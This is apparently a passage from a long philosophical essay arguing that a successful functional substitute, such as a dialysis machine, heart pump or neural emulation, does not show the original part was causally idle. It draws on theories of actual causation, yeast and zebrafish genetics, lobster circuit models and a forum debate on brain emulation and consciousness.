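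3. X contains nothing superfluous. X may be a group of variables, and no smaller group taken from it would meet the other two conditions.

In Halpern's main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, whichever other facts we hold fixed.

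Nephrons in a person with the implant are in Suzy's position. While the nephrons work, the implant provides 0 clearance. If we hold the implant at 0 and set the nephrons to 0, clearance falls from 100 to 0, so the nephrons are an actual cause of normal clearance. The presence of the implant is not an actual cause, because removing it from someone whose nephrons work leaves clearance at 100. After the nephrons fail, the implant provides 100 and becomes the cause.

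Halpern required actual values because earlier versions of the definition, which allowed other values, counted too many things as causes. In one of his examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. Under the earlier versions, the antidote was a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Under the simplified version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but it and the assassin's restraint together are a cause.

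*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defends freezing a backup at its actual value as a way to isolate causation along a particular path. If everything off the path stays as it actually was, any change that still reaches the outcome must have travelled along the path. Freezing the backup can still look like a way to get the answer one wants, and the paper acknowledges that it seems somewhat ad hoc at first.

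A railway example shows that this does not settle every case. An engineer flips a switch, sending a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and most people would say that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. But suppose a model has separate variables for whether the train takes the left track and whether it takes the right. The left-track variable is 0 because the train goes right. If we hold it at 0 and leave the switch unflipped, the train never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause. Halpern answers that we should discount this hypothetical situation as abnormal, because the switch points left and the train does not go left.

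Someone could make the same complaint about the nephrons, since an implant that fails to start when it should is abnormal too. I think the best answer is to look at the route itself. Physiologists can measure less urea leaving a kidney than entering it, while the implant removes none. The railway switch, by contrast, only selects which track the train takes.

Any such verdict depends on the variables in the model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that something is a cause only relative to a particular model, and think the argument should then be about which model represents the situation better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, also stress the importance of choosing variables. If a model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, no definition could separate Suzy from Billy, because the model treats them alike.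 Halpern separates them by adding variables for whose rock hits. In the same way, a model that records only whether nephrons are present, whether an implant is present and whether the blood is clean cannot show which of the two is cleaning it. For that, we need to know what each is doing, which we cannot learn from the final output.

### One sufficient set among several

In *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie (1965) reached a similar view without equations by considering what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. Mackie argued that they mean it was a needed part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. They cannot mean that the short circuit was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, or that it was sufficient, because a fire also needs something inflammable nearby and no working sprinkler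 in the right place. Mackie called such a part an "inus condition", from the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

In his notation, A is an inus condition of P if P occurs exactly when

(AX or Y)

is true, and neither A nor X is enough for P by itself. Let P be clean blood and A be working nephrons. X is whatever the nephrons need, such as a supply of blood at adequate pressure. Y is everything required for successful dialysis, including a machine, a supply of dialysate and access to a blood vessel. (What Hempel called functional equivalents appear here as alternatives that can make the formula true.)

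For A to have caused P on a particular occasion, Mackie usually also requires that A and X were both present and that any alternative in Y that does not include A was absent. A healthy person who is not on dialysis meets these conditions. In a dialysis patient whose nephrons have stopped working, A is absent and Y is present, so the machine caused P. Y is in the formula for the healthy person too, but it does not help clean that person's blood because it is absent.

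Mackie also noticed that some other factor K might replace A and combine with the same X, making KX sufficient too. A transplanted kidney would be an example, since it uses the patient's own blood supply. Even then, A counts as a non-redundant part of AX, because X alone would not be sufficient.

Mackie also applied the account to a case with a backup. Two members of a criminal organisation, Smith and Jones, carry out a crime, but their boss would have sent others if they had stayed at home. Their absence and the boss's readiness to send others would together also have been sufficient for the crime. But Smith and Jones were not absent, so that second set of conditions was incomplete, and they caused the crime. Mackie admitted that we cannot call their actions necessary in the circumstances, as we usually can with a cause. He concluded that the informal summary was wrong and kept the formal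 account.

Cases in which both routes are complete are less clear. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes pre-emption, in which only one of two sufficient routes operates, from overdetermination, in which both do. Suzy, the criminals and the nephrons in a person with the implant are all cases of pre-emption. Connecting a perfect machine to someone with healthy kidneys would be overdetermination if the outcome we care about is a clearance of at least 100, because either source would be enough if the other stopped.

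On Halpern's definition, neither source is then a cause by itself, but each is part of a joint cause made up of both. He adds that if the model includes variables for how the outcome came about, each can be a cause by itself. Mackie thought our ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer when two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, and that we are free to decide what to say. Neither Halpern nor Mackie would conclude that the bullets did nothing.

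### What a successful substitution shows

Under Mackie's formula, if A is absent and P still occurs, then something other than A can complete a sufficient condition for P. A successful substitution therefore shows that the original part was not necessary for that output under those conditions.

A substitute may depend on many conditions. A patient on dialysis needs electricity, clean water, staff and a blood vessel that can be connected to the machine, and nephrons need none of these. A substitute that works for a four-hour session may not work for ten years, and one that suits a patient at rest may fail during a fever. The result of a substitution applies only to the circumstances in which it was tested, unless there is another reason to extend it.

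It also covers only the output that somebody has checked. Tubule cells also make the hormone calcitriol, so the model needs a second equation. Let V be the amount that these cells supply, again with 100 as normal, and suppose that the machine supplies none:

C = N + M

V = N

Replacing the nephrons with the perfect machine leaves C at 100, but V falls from 100 to 0. A doctor who measured only clearance would conclude that the machine had fully replaced the nephrons.

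Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular effect Y. Connecting the machine is not a clean intervention on the nephrons with respect to clearance, because the machine affects clearance independently of them. It is a clean intervention with respect to calcitriol, because in this model the machine does not affect calcitriol. The fall in V therefore measures the nephrons' contribution to calcitriol, just as it would if the surgeon had removed them and added nothing.

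Prescribing calcitriol would bring V back to 100 and hide that contribution too. The original part was not necessary for any output that a substitute preserves. But even a substitute that preserved every output would not show that the part had been idle, because the swap would still change two variables at once for each output.

### Are nephrons too specific to be the cause?

The best defense of the idleness inference is that nephrons do clean blood, but what matters is that something clears it at the right rate, whether or not it is a nephron. The blood is still cleared at that rate when a machine takes over, so perhaps this clearance was the real cause all along, and the details of how a kidney does it were irrelevant.

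This reply draws on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle that causes should be proportional to their effects. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts his example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red. Scarlet is too specific, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

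The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea precise in 2009. For List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold in all relevantly similar situations:

- Where F is present, G is present.
- Where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose that a drug always cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more and never at smaller doses. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The cause of the recovery is that the dose was at least 150 mg. It is not that the dose was more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would have failed, or that it was exactly 150 mg, because the patient might otherwise have taken 200 mg and still recovered.

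List and Menzies apply this to intentions and the particular brain states that realise them, or make them up, on a given occasion. Researchers recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets, and could predict the target from the firing rates with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different firing sequences can produce the same overall rates. If one sequence had not occurred, another realising the same intention would probably have led to the same reach. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the particular sequence, caused the reach.

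One could argue in the same way that the cause of clean blood is that something clears it, and that "nephrons clear it" is too specific to be the cause. The reply also matters for consciousness, because an experience that depended on one substrate might be too specific to cause talk about experience.

But List and Menzies's conditions do not rule out the nephrons of an ordinary healthy person as causes. List and Menzies prove that a general property and its specific realiser can both cause the same effect. This requires that the general property make a difference to the effect, and that the effect be absent in the nearest situations where the general property is present without that realiser. For someone with no machine at hand, nothing clears the blood in the nearest situations without working nephrons. No nearby situation has a different blood-cleaner, so the second requirement is not violated,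 and "nephrons clear the blood" and "something clears the blood" are both causes. Sophie's target is different because a slight change in its shade would still leave it red, while getting from kidneys to a dialysis machine takes much more than a slight change.

Someone with the implant does have a different blood-cleaner close by. If that person's nephrons stopped, the implant would start and the blood would stay clean, so the nephrons fail the second condition. Oddly, removing the implant's battery would make the nephrons a cause of clean blood, although nothing in the kidneys had changed. List and Menzies say in a note that they are setting pre-emption aside, so this is not a fair objection to their account of intentions. But it does mean that their conditions cannot show that a part with a backup is idle. Pre-emption is the kind of case that Halpern and Mackie were trying to handle.

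Being too specific is also different from being idle. Sophie stops pecking if the scarlet disappears from her target and no other red replaces it, whereas clearance stays at 100 if the clip disappears from the kidney and nothing replaces it. Nephrons are like the scarlet. List and Menzies give an example that is more like the clip, in which a man takes a contraceptive pill and does not get pregnant. That result is guaranteed whether or not he takes the pill.

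The reply also proves too much. In a dialysis patient, the machine is as specific as nephrons are in anyone else. If nephrons are idle because a machine could do their work, then the machine is idle too, since nephrons could do its work. It would follow that something cleans the patient's blood but no particular thing does. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, himself warned against a perversion of proportionality that would "lay waste to all causal relations". He was discussing a different extension of the principle, but the same worry applies here.

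A weaker reading of proportionality avoids these difficulties. *Proportionality* notes that Yablo claims at least that "the red colour caused the pecking" is preferable to "the scarlet colour caused the pecking", and also makes the stronger claim that the statement about scarlet is false. If the statement about scarlet is only less informative, a specific realiser can still be a cause. A doctor might reasonably say that a patient's blood is clean because something is filtering it, and then add that in this patient nephrons do the filtering.

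Philosophers have not settled which reading is right, or how to make the strong one precise. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) finds two problems in List and Menzies's account and offers a different version of proportionality that still allows for general causes. Philosophers also disagree about which situations count as relevantly similar. List and Menzies think that researchers in sciences such as psychology usually expect a causal claim to hold even when the underlying physical details change, which tends to rule out specific realisers as causes.

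Jaegwon Kim, whose work List and Menzies criticise, rejects their starting point. He holds that causation is one thing producing another, a stronger relation than a pattern of differences across possible situations. Nephrons plainly produce clean blood in this sense, but List and Menzies reply that nobody has clearly explained what production is. Woodward (2015), in *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, presents his account as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is. Even someone who doubts that interventions reveal the nature of causation can use his conditions to see that a swap is a poor test of whether a part was idle.

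How specific a cause should be also depends on how specifically we describe the effect. List and Menzies point out that if the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, crimson would be the cause and red would be too general. If the effect is normal clearance, "something clears the blood" fits as the cause. If the effect also includes a normal supply of calcitriol, a machine that only clears blood does not produce it, and "working nephrons" fits better.

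## Living systems that keep working after a part is removed or replaced

We knew what every part of the causal model contributed because we had written the equations. Biologists have to work this out by interfering with a part or comparing systems in which it differs, and the system often keeps working much as before.

Geneticists have deleted yeast genes one at a time, although the cell may make up for the loss by itself. Neuroscientists have compared intact nerve circuits that produce the same rhythm through very different connections. Surgeons have implanted pumps in people with failing hearts. Of these three cases, only the pump is a substitute in the way that a dialysis machine is, because engineers designed it to do the heart's work.

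### Deleting genes in yeast

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and for about 5,000 of them geneticists have made a strain that lacks just that gene. In each strain, they replaced the gene with a DNA label that does not perform the gene's function but lets researchers grow thousands of strains together and then count the cells of each.

About 17 per cent of yeast genes are essential even in rich medium, a broth with plenty of nutrients, according to *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) report in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* that, for about 80 per cent of genes, deletion has no obvious effect in rich medium.

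A deletion with no obvious effect may still have a measurable one. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* reports that when researchers carefully measured the growth of more than 500 strains from an earlier set, 40 per cent grew worse in either rich or minimal medium. Hillenmeyer and colleagues found many more effects by changing the conditions. They ran 1,144 growth tests, exposing the strains to various chemicals and other stresses, and found that 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one test.

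Yeast without the genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid, can still take it in from rich medium through a transport protein. The loss of the genes becomes apparent in cold or under high pressure, which reduce the supply of this transporter, so the yeast grows poorly. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, found that strains unable to make tryptophan or its precursor were also sensitive to 1,138 chemicals. They suggest that these chemicals interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan.

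If removing a gene has an effect under new conditions, that does not prove the gene was working under the old ones. *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues, 2010) lists a drug transporter among the proteins that yeast needs to grow normally in certain antifungal drugs. In a flask with no drug, the transporter may have nothing to transport, in which case it would play no causal role in the cell's growth there. The tryptophan genes may or may not be similarly idle in rich medium. Finding out would require measuring whether cells in that medium make any of their own tryptophan. A substitute for the yeast cell could pass a test in rich medium even if it could neither transport the drugs nor make tryptophan.

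Whether a gene is essential also depends on the organism's other genes. According to the same yeast protocol, 39 of about 800 genes that are essential in the standard laboratory strain were essential in some of 18 natural strains but not in others. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* describes a similar test in worms, in which 45 of 175 genes previously classed as nonessential were essential in at least one of three wild strains.

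### Genes whose relatives take over

A cell can also change after a deletion in ways that hide the loss. Yeast strains usually go through several rounds of growth before anyone tests them. *Saturated Transposon Analysis in Yeast as a one-step method* warns that new mutations can arise in that time and mask the original defect, making too many genes look unimportant. Some animals can compensate more quickly, without a new mutation.

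In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene that encodes a protein in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. Fish with a damaging mutation in the gene looked normal, but those with an intact gene had severe blood vessel defects when they received a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making the protein.

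*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that many differences between mutants and morpholino-treated fish come from toxic or unintended effects. To check whether the morpholino was simply poisoning the fish, Rossi and colleagues also gave it to the mutants, and found them less sensitive to it than their normal siblings. A general poison should have harmed both equally, whereas a molecule that acts by blocking *egfl7* should do less to fish that have no working *egfl7*.

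Several other genes were more active in the mutants, but not in the morpholino-treated fish. Some of these genes also make proteins for the material around cells, and they could repair the defects in the treated fish. A third method, which interferes with the copying of *egfl7* into RNA, also caused severe defects and did not raise the activity of the other genes.

These mutations leave the cell with faulty messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which the cell makes protein. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cell breaks this RNA down, and that the breakdown raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. The trigger is therefore the breakdown of the RNA rather than the lack of the protein, unlike in the causal model, where failing nephrons switched on the implant.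 Deleting the whole gene leaves no RNA to break down, so it does not set off this response and tends to do more harm.

In mouse cells with a faulty version of the gene *Actg1*, a related gene, *Actg2*, is unusually active. El-Brolosy and colleagues added a working copy of *Actg1*, so that the cells no longer lacked the protein, and could still study the raised activity of *Actg2*. They also identified RNA fragments that activate related genes when added to cells.

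A mutation of this kind is therefore a poor test of what a protein does, because it removes the protein and also, by a separate route, raises the activity of related proteins. Lowering the amount of protein, or deleting the whole gene, comes closer to changing one thing at a time.

It isn't clear how common this response is. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* lists evidence from worms, silkworms, zebrafish, mice and human cells, but describes the exact trigger as still under debate. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, looked for it in 282 wild yeast strains. They found 2,863 cases in which one of a strain's two copies of a gene had a mutation that probably cuts the protein short. The cells broke down the faulty RNA but showed no clear sign of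 compensation. Each strain in the yeast deletion collection lacks a whole gene, so it should not show this response anyway. The many strains that grow normally must do so for other reasons, such as having a second route to the same product.

### One rhythm from many circuits

In lobsters and crabs, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its patterns is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. Other researchers have wired electronic neurons into living circuits of this kind. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) instead asked how many different complete circuits would produce a normal rhythm.

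They built a computer model with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to practically fix the voltage of the receiving neuron. The neurons came in five, five and six versions. That gives

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

circuits, and Prinz and colleagues simulated every one. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts of firing. A circuit passed if all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. In all, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 per cent.

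Among the successful circuits, six of the seven synapses varied over the whole range of strengths, including zero. The seventh, between the second group to fire and the third, was almost always weak. Prinz and colleagues then chose three successful circuits with different speeds and, for each, kept only the circuits that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features. Most synapse strengths still varied over the whole range.

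Each of six synapses is missing from some circuit with a normal rhythm, but this doesn't show that the synapses do nothing. When Prinz and colleagues kept the same neurons and changed only the synapses, some circuits fired in the wrong order, and in others two of the three neurons fell silent. A circuit can do without a particular synapse only if its other settings are right, and nearly 98 per cent of the combinations of settings failed.

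The simulations show what could produce the rhythm, but real lobsters may not vary in the same way. Prinz and colleagues took the rhythms from living animals but chose the synapse strengths themselves. They cite measurements showing that ion currents in the same neuron differ severalfold between animals, though that is much less than the range of strengths in the model. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how nature builds circuits. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* has since found a similar pattern with a different kind of model. Its circuits had closely matched rhythms, but seven of their 15 settings spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

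A circuit has many more settings than its rhythm has features, so circuits with different settings can easily produce similar rhythms. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences "cryptic" and explains that disturbing the circuits can reveal them. For example, injecting current can shift the neurons' timing in a way that reveals how strongly they are connected. Heat and changes in acidity are harsher tests because they alter many parts of a circuit at once, by different amounts. Circuits whose rhythms are normally similar can then break down in different ways.

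The results also depend on what is disturbed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm withstands changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. Real circuits also have to work while chemicals in the animal retune them, and Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer of their circuits might pass a test that included this.

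### Hearts with little pulse

A left ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons attach to a failing heart, which stays in place. It takes blood from the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies most of the body, and pumps it into the main artery. Modern versions use a spinning rotor, so the blood flows continuously and the patient has little pulse. If the heart's function is to circulate blood, the pulse might seem as incidental as the noise of the heartbeat.

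However, many patients with these pumps bleed from the stomach or bowel. *Outcome Through the Years of Left-Ventricular Assist Devices Therapy* reports such bleeding in 2,717 of 10,470 patients (26 per cent) who received the pumps between 2006 and 2014. Among patients with third-generation pumps who joined a registry between 2017 and 2020, 1,010 of 6,425 (15.7 per cent) had such bleeding. The newer pumps may well cause less bleeding, but the two groups may also have differed in their other treatment and in how long doctors followed them.

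Blood tests show that virtually all patients with continuous-flow pumps develop a defect in von Willebrand factor, according to *Perioperative onset of acquired von Willebrand syndrome*. This protein helps platelets stick to an injured vessel. It forms chains, and the longest are the most effective. Rauch, Susen and Zieger (2019), in *Acquired von Willebrand Syndrome in Patients With Ventricular Assist Device*, link the defect to high shear, the force on blood when neighbouring layers move at very different speeds. Shear in the pump changes the protein's shape, and the longest chains are lost.

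The pump causes the defect by acting on the blood, so the defect doesn't show that the pump fails to perform one of the heart's functions. We also can't conclude from the bleeding alone that a heartbeat normally helps prevent it.

The missing pulse may matter. *Clinically Actionable Prevention and Management of Major Complications* says that a weaker pulse may encourage angiodysplasia, the growth of abnormal gut vessels that bleed easily. Patients also take drugs to prevent clots, but *Late Complications Following Continuous-Flow Left Ventricular Assist Device Implantation* reports more gut bleeding than these drugs would explain. The clotting defect alone can't explain the bleeding either, since nearly all patients have it and only a minority bleed from the gut.

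Gut bleeding has been a bigger problem with continuous-flow pumps than with older pumps that produce a pulse, according to *Rotary mechanical circulatory support systems*. But *Is there a difference in bleeding after left ventricular assist device implant* cites registry data in which patients with pulsatile pumps and those with one type of continuous-flow pump bled equally often overall. These findings are compatible because only 18 per cent of first bleeds in the registry were in the gut, so a difference there could easily be hidden in the total. Even a clear difference in gut bleeding would not prove that the pulse was responsible, since the pumps differ in other ways too.

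The heart also makes hormones. When its upper chambers, the atria, stretch, they release atrial natriuretic peptide, which makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. *Perioperative acute kidney injury* reports that heart-surgery patients with severe heart failure were less likely to need dialysis or similar treatment if they received low doses of a manufactured version of this hormone.

Levels of this hormone and a related one, B-type natriuretic peptide, fall in patients with assist devices. This may be because the heart, which is still there, is under less strain, rather than because the device omits another function. *Biomarkers in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Device* describes a study of 63 patients in which the level of a marker for the B-type hormone after the operation depended on a measure of pressure on the left side of the heart. In animals with such pumps, the atrial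 hormone still rose when pressure in the veins went up.

A total artificial heart replaces both ventricles, which are the main source of the B-type hormone. A low level in a recipient would therefore have a different meaning, because the tissue that made the hormone is gone. Surgeons usually leave part of the atria, so production of the atrial hormone may continue. Giving the patient the missing hormone and observing how their body handles salt and water would show how much the loss matters, as erythropoietin injections did for anaemia in dialysis patients.

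### Genes that seem to do nothing

Tests under new conditions revealed what yeast's tryptophan genes can do, and measuring another output revealed the clotting defect in patients with heart pumps. Some parts may have shown no effect in either kind of test. Yeast is a good place to look for them because researchers have tested its genes so thoroughly. Turco and colleagues combined 14,495 screens of the deletion strains from 531 studies. Just over half of the screens measured growth, across 7,536 environments. The rest measured other outputs, such as the activity of other genes, the acidity inside the cell and the location of proteins.

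Almost every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen. Turco and colleagues take this as support for the idea that no gene is truly dispensable, but I think the evidence is weaker than it sounds. They counted an effect as strong if a strain's result was more than three standard deviations from the most typical result. On a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of results lie that far out by chance, and the tenth of genes with the fewest strong effects had them in less than 0.3 per cent of screens.

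With thousands of screens, even a gene that did nothing would probably appear to have some strong effects by chance. A strain that went through 7,500 growth screens would show about 20. This estimate is rough because it assumes a bell curve, which real results do not follow exactly. Still, for the least responsive genes, a single strong effect is almost no evidence that the gene does anything.

Repeating the screens would help identify real effects, because they should recur. Turco and colleagues compared eight independent screens of growth on glycerol, which yeast can use only if it can respire. On average, 71 per cent of the strains that failed in one screen also failed in at least five of the eight. If a gene's rare effects never recurred, that would be better evidence that it does nothing than their rarity alone.

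Such a gene might still have a backup. The genes with the fewest effects were more likely to have a paralogue, a related gene that arose by duplication, than those with the most. Researchers can test for a backup by deleting both genes. Many paralogues are only partial backups, though. Hillenmeyer and colleagues found in 2010 that deleting either gene in a pair tended to harm growth, and in similar conditions, which would not happen if each could fully replace the other.

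If a gene still showed no effect after all of this, nobody could prove that it was idle in every respect and circumstance, because there is always another chemical to try or molecule to measure. But biologists can get direct evidence about whether it contributes to a cell's growth under particular conditions. If a cell in rich medium makes no RNA or protein from the gene, the gene's products contribute nothing to the cell's growth there, even if the cell would need them in the cold. If the cell makes the protein and uses what it produces to grow, the protein is contributing, whether or not the cell has a backup.

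## Equivalence at one level and difference below it

FeepingCreature replied to Juno_Watt that engineers design dialysis machines to do what kidneys do, and contrasted this with copying a kidney part by part. FeepingCreature wrote that if somebody made such a copy but forgot a type of cell that does something in the kidney, the copy would not work, and that if it did work, we should question whether those cells do anything in kidneys.

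### Copies and designed substitutes

FeepingCreature is right about the copied kidney. In the causal model, the nephrons' contribution was visible when they were removed but not when a machine replaced them. Leaving a type of cell out of a copy is like removing the nephrons without replacing them.

Made-up probabilities can illustrate how much the method of construction matters. Suppose we start at even odds that a part, X, is idle, so that out of 200 such cases, X is idle in 100 and active in 100.

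People who know nothing about X make a copy in each case and leave X out. The copy works in all 100 cases where X is idle and, by luck, in 5 of the 100 where X is active. So X is idle in 100 of the 105 cases where the copy works, or about 95 per cent.

Now suppose engineers try to produce the same output by any means they like, and succeed 60 per cent of the time whether or not X is active in the original. Then 120 substitutes work, and X is idle in 60 of those cases, so the probability that X is idle is still 50 per cent.

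The general rule is

odds that X is idle, after a success = odds before × (chance of success if X is idle ÷ chance of success if X is active)

The ratio in brackets is 20 for the copy and 1 for the designed substitute. A success is evidence that X is idle only if success is more likely when X is idle than when X is active.

Even a working copy may be weaker evidence than the example suggests. Living systems often keep working when parts are missing, as the yeast deletions showed. If a copy without an active X would work 80 per cent of the time even when X is active in the original, its success raises the probability that X is idle only from 50 to 56 per cent. The starting odds also matter. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that X is active should still be 83 per cent sure after a copy with the original 5 per cent chance succeeds.

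What we can conclude also depends on which function we test. If a copied kidney without the cells that make erythropoietin cleared the blood normally, we could conclude only that those cells do nothing to clear blood.

### Copying down to the synapse

FeepingCreature came to suspect that Juno_Watt was using "functional equivalence" in a different sense. Juno_Watt seemed to mean a system that behaves the same way, however different it is inside, while FeepingCreature meant replacing each neuron with something that does the same computation. FeepingCreature thought only "a very very bored deity" would build a system with the same behaviour but a different design, but accepted that such a system might lack qualia.

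Juno_Watt answered that the builders of an emulation are also working to a specification, because they set out to duplicate a particular person's functioning, including what that person says. It would therefore be no coincidence if the emulation talked about qualia as the person did. Only an atom-by-atom copy would avoid this objection, but Juno_Watt's opponents had said that copying the synapses was enough.

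Which of them is right depends on where X is. Suppose X is a group of neurons that nobody has noticed. An emulation based on an incomplete map of the brain leaves them out, just as the copied kidney left out a type of cell. If the emulation works anyway, X probably did nothing.

Suppose instead that X is a chemical process inside each synapse. To emulate a synapse, the builders measure how it responds to various inputs and write a program that gives the same responses. If X affects those responses, the measurements include its effect, even if the builders have never heard of X, and the program reproduces that effect by other means. The emulation should work whether X is active or idle, so its success leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

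(The result would be different if the builders wrote the program from a textbook account of synapses that omitted X, and never adjusted it to fit their measurements. If their program matched real synapses anyway, that would be good evidence that X is idle in producing the response.)

An emulation made by fitting each synapse to measurements is therefore a copy down to the level of the synapse and a designed substitute below it. Juno_Watt was worried about the differences below the synapse.

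FeepingCreature accepted that a neuron-level equivalent might talk about qualia without having any if most of the brain's computation happened on a much smaller scale. But if neurons do the computing, somebody could trace the impulses behind a remark back to the senses and check that each neuron computed the same thing in both systems. FeepingCreature asked what would then distinguish the two. An identity theorist would answer that the physical process carrying out the computation could still differ. Tracing the impulses cannot show whether experience depends on the computation alone or also on that process.

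### Why stop at synapses?

Another commenter, Kawoomba, asked Yudkowsky why he wanted the synapses to match. Kawoomba was not sure what a matching structure could add if the emulated person behaved exactly like the original. If it did add something, it seemed arbitrary to stop at synapses rather than continue towards atoms. Kawoomba suspected that the choice of synapses reflected what was fashionable in the scientific literature.

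Yudkowsky started with small parts because nobody can run the same brain twice from the same state to check that an emulation behaves identically. But researchers could test a small enough part repeatedly, compare it with its emulation, and then use the verified method throughout the brain. They would also check that the emulated person talked and acted normally, in case they had missed something. Yudkowsky would accept a coarser program too, if somebody first simulated the parts of synapses very accurately and then showed that the coarser program was equivalent.

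Yudkowsky replied that he did not insist on going lower because his criterion was sufficient, not necessary. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, since a sufficient condition does not have to mark a natural boundary. If matching the synapses is enough, matching the atoms would be too, and matching something coarser than synapses might be.

But the reply does not show that matching the synapses is enough. Juno_Watt asked why Yudkowsky was so confident about the synaptic level when there are further levels below it. An emulation that matched the synapses perfectly would produce the same speech, but it would have the same experience only if experience depends on nothing below the synapse.

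A commenter called badtheatre asked what counts as a match. Requiring every point in one system to correspond to a point in the other seemed too strict to the commenter, but allowing any one-to-one correspondence seemed too loose. A program could store the starting state of some reversible computation and then count 1, 2, 3 and so on. We could pair each number with a state of the computation, even though the program does none of the computing.

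Woodward's interventions help distinguish a real computation from the counting program. Changing a state halfway through a real computation changes the later states in a particular way, but changing the counting program's stored starting state makes no difference to the next number. So functional equivalence at a given level needs more than a list of paired states. Changing a state in one system should also have the same consequences as changing its partner in the other.

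### The same answers from different circuits

Two systems behave alike if all their parts match and are connected in the same way, but they can also behave alike when their parts or connections differ. Two small circuits can illustrate this. Each has three switches and a lamp that should light when an odd number of switches are up. A number's parity is whether it is odd or even.

Both circuits use a gate that gives 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A switch counts as 1 when it is up.

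The first circuit has one gate and one stored bit, which starts at 0. It reads the switches one at a time, compares each with the stored bit, and stores the result. After the third switch, the stored bit controls the lamp. If only the first and third switches are up, the bit goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and returns to 0, so the lamp stays dark.

The second circuit has two gates and stores nothing. The first gate compares the first two switches. The second compares the result with the third switch and controls the lamp. With the first and third switches up, the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the lamp again stays dark.

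The circuits agree for all eight settings of the switches, so nobody could tell them apart by watching only the switches and the lamp. Inside, the stored-bit circuit is recurrent, which means that a part's output can come back and affect what that part does next. The two-gate circuit is feedforward, because signals pass through it in one direction only. An engineer can turn the recurrent circuit into the feedforward one by supplying a separate gate for each step, instead of using one gate repeatedly. This is called unfolding. (The first step compares a switch with 0, which changes nothing, so two gates are enough for three switches.)

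The recurrent circuit uses its stored bit, even though the feedforward circuit works without one. If somebody holds the bit at 0 whenever the gate reads it, the lamp shows only whether the third switch is up.

### The unfolding argument

Some scientific theories tie consciousness to recurrence. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas is unconscious, and conscious vision begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number called phi, which measures how much information the system generates as a whole through its parts' effects on one another. On this theory, a purely feedforward system has a phi of zero and no experience.

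*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of integrated information theory, illustrates this with a light detector that drives an output. The output doesn't feed back to the detector, so under the theory the device is unconscious. The same holds for any feedforward system, however complicated. A later version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, accepts that an unconscious feedforward system could in principle reproduce any behaviour of a conscious recurrent system.

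Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this into an objection to such theories, which they call causal structure theories. Their premises are roughly these:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the other way round.
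3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain produces it.

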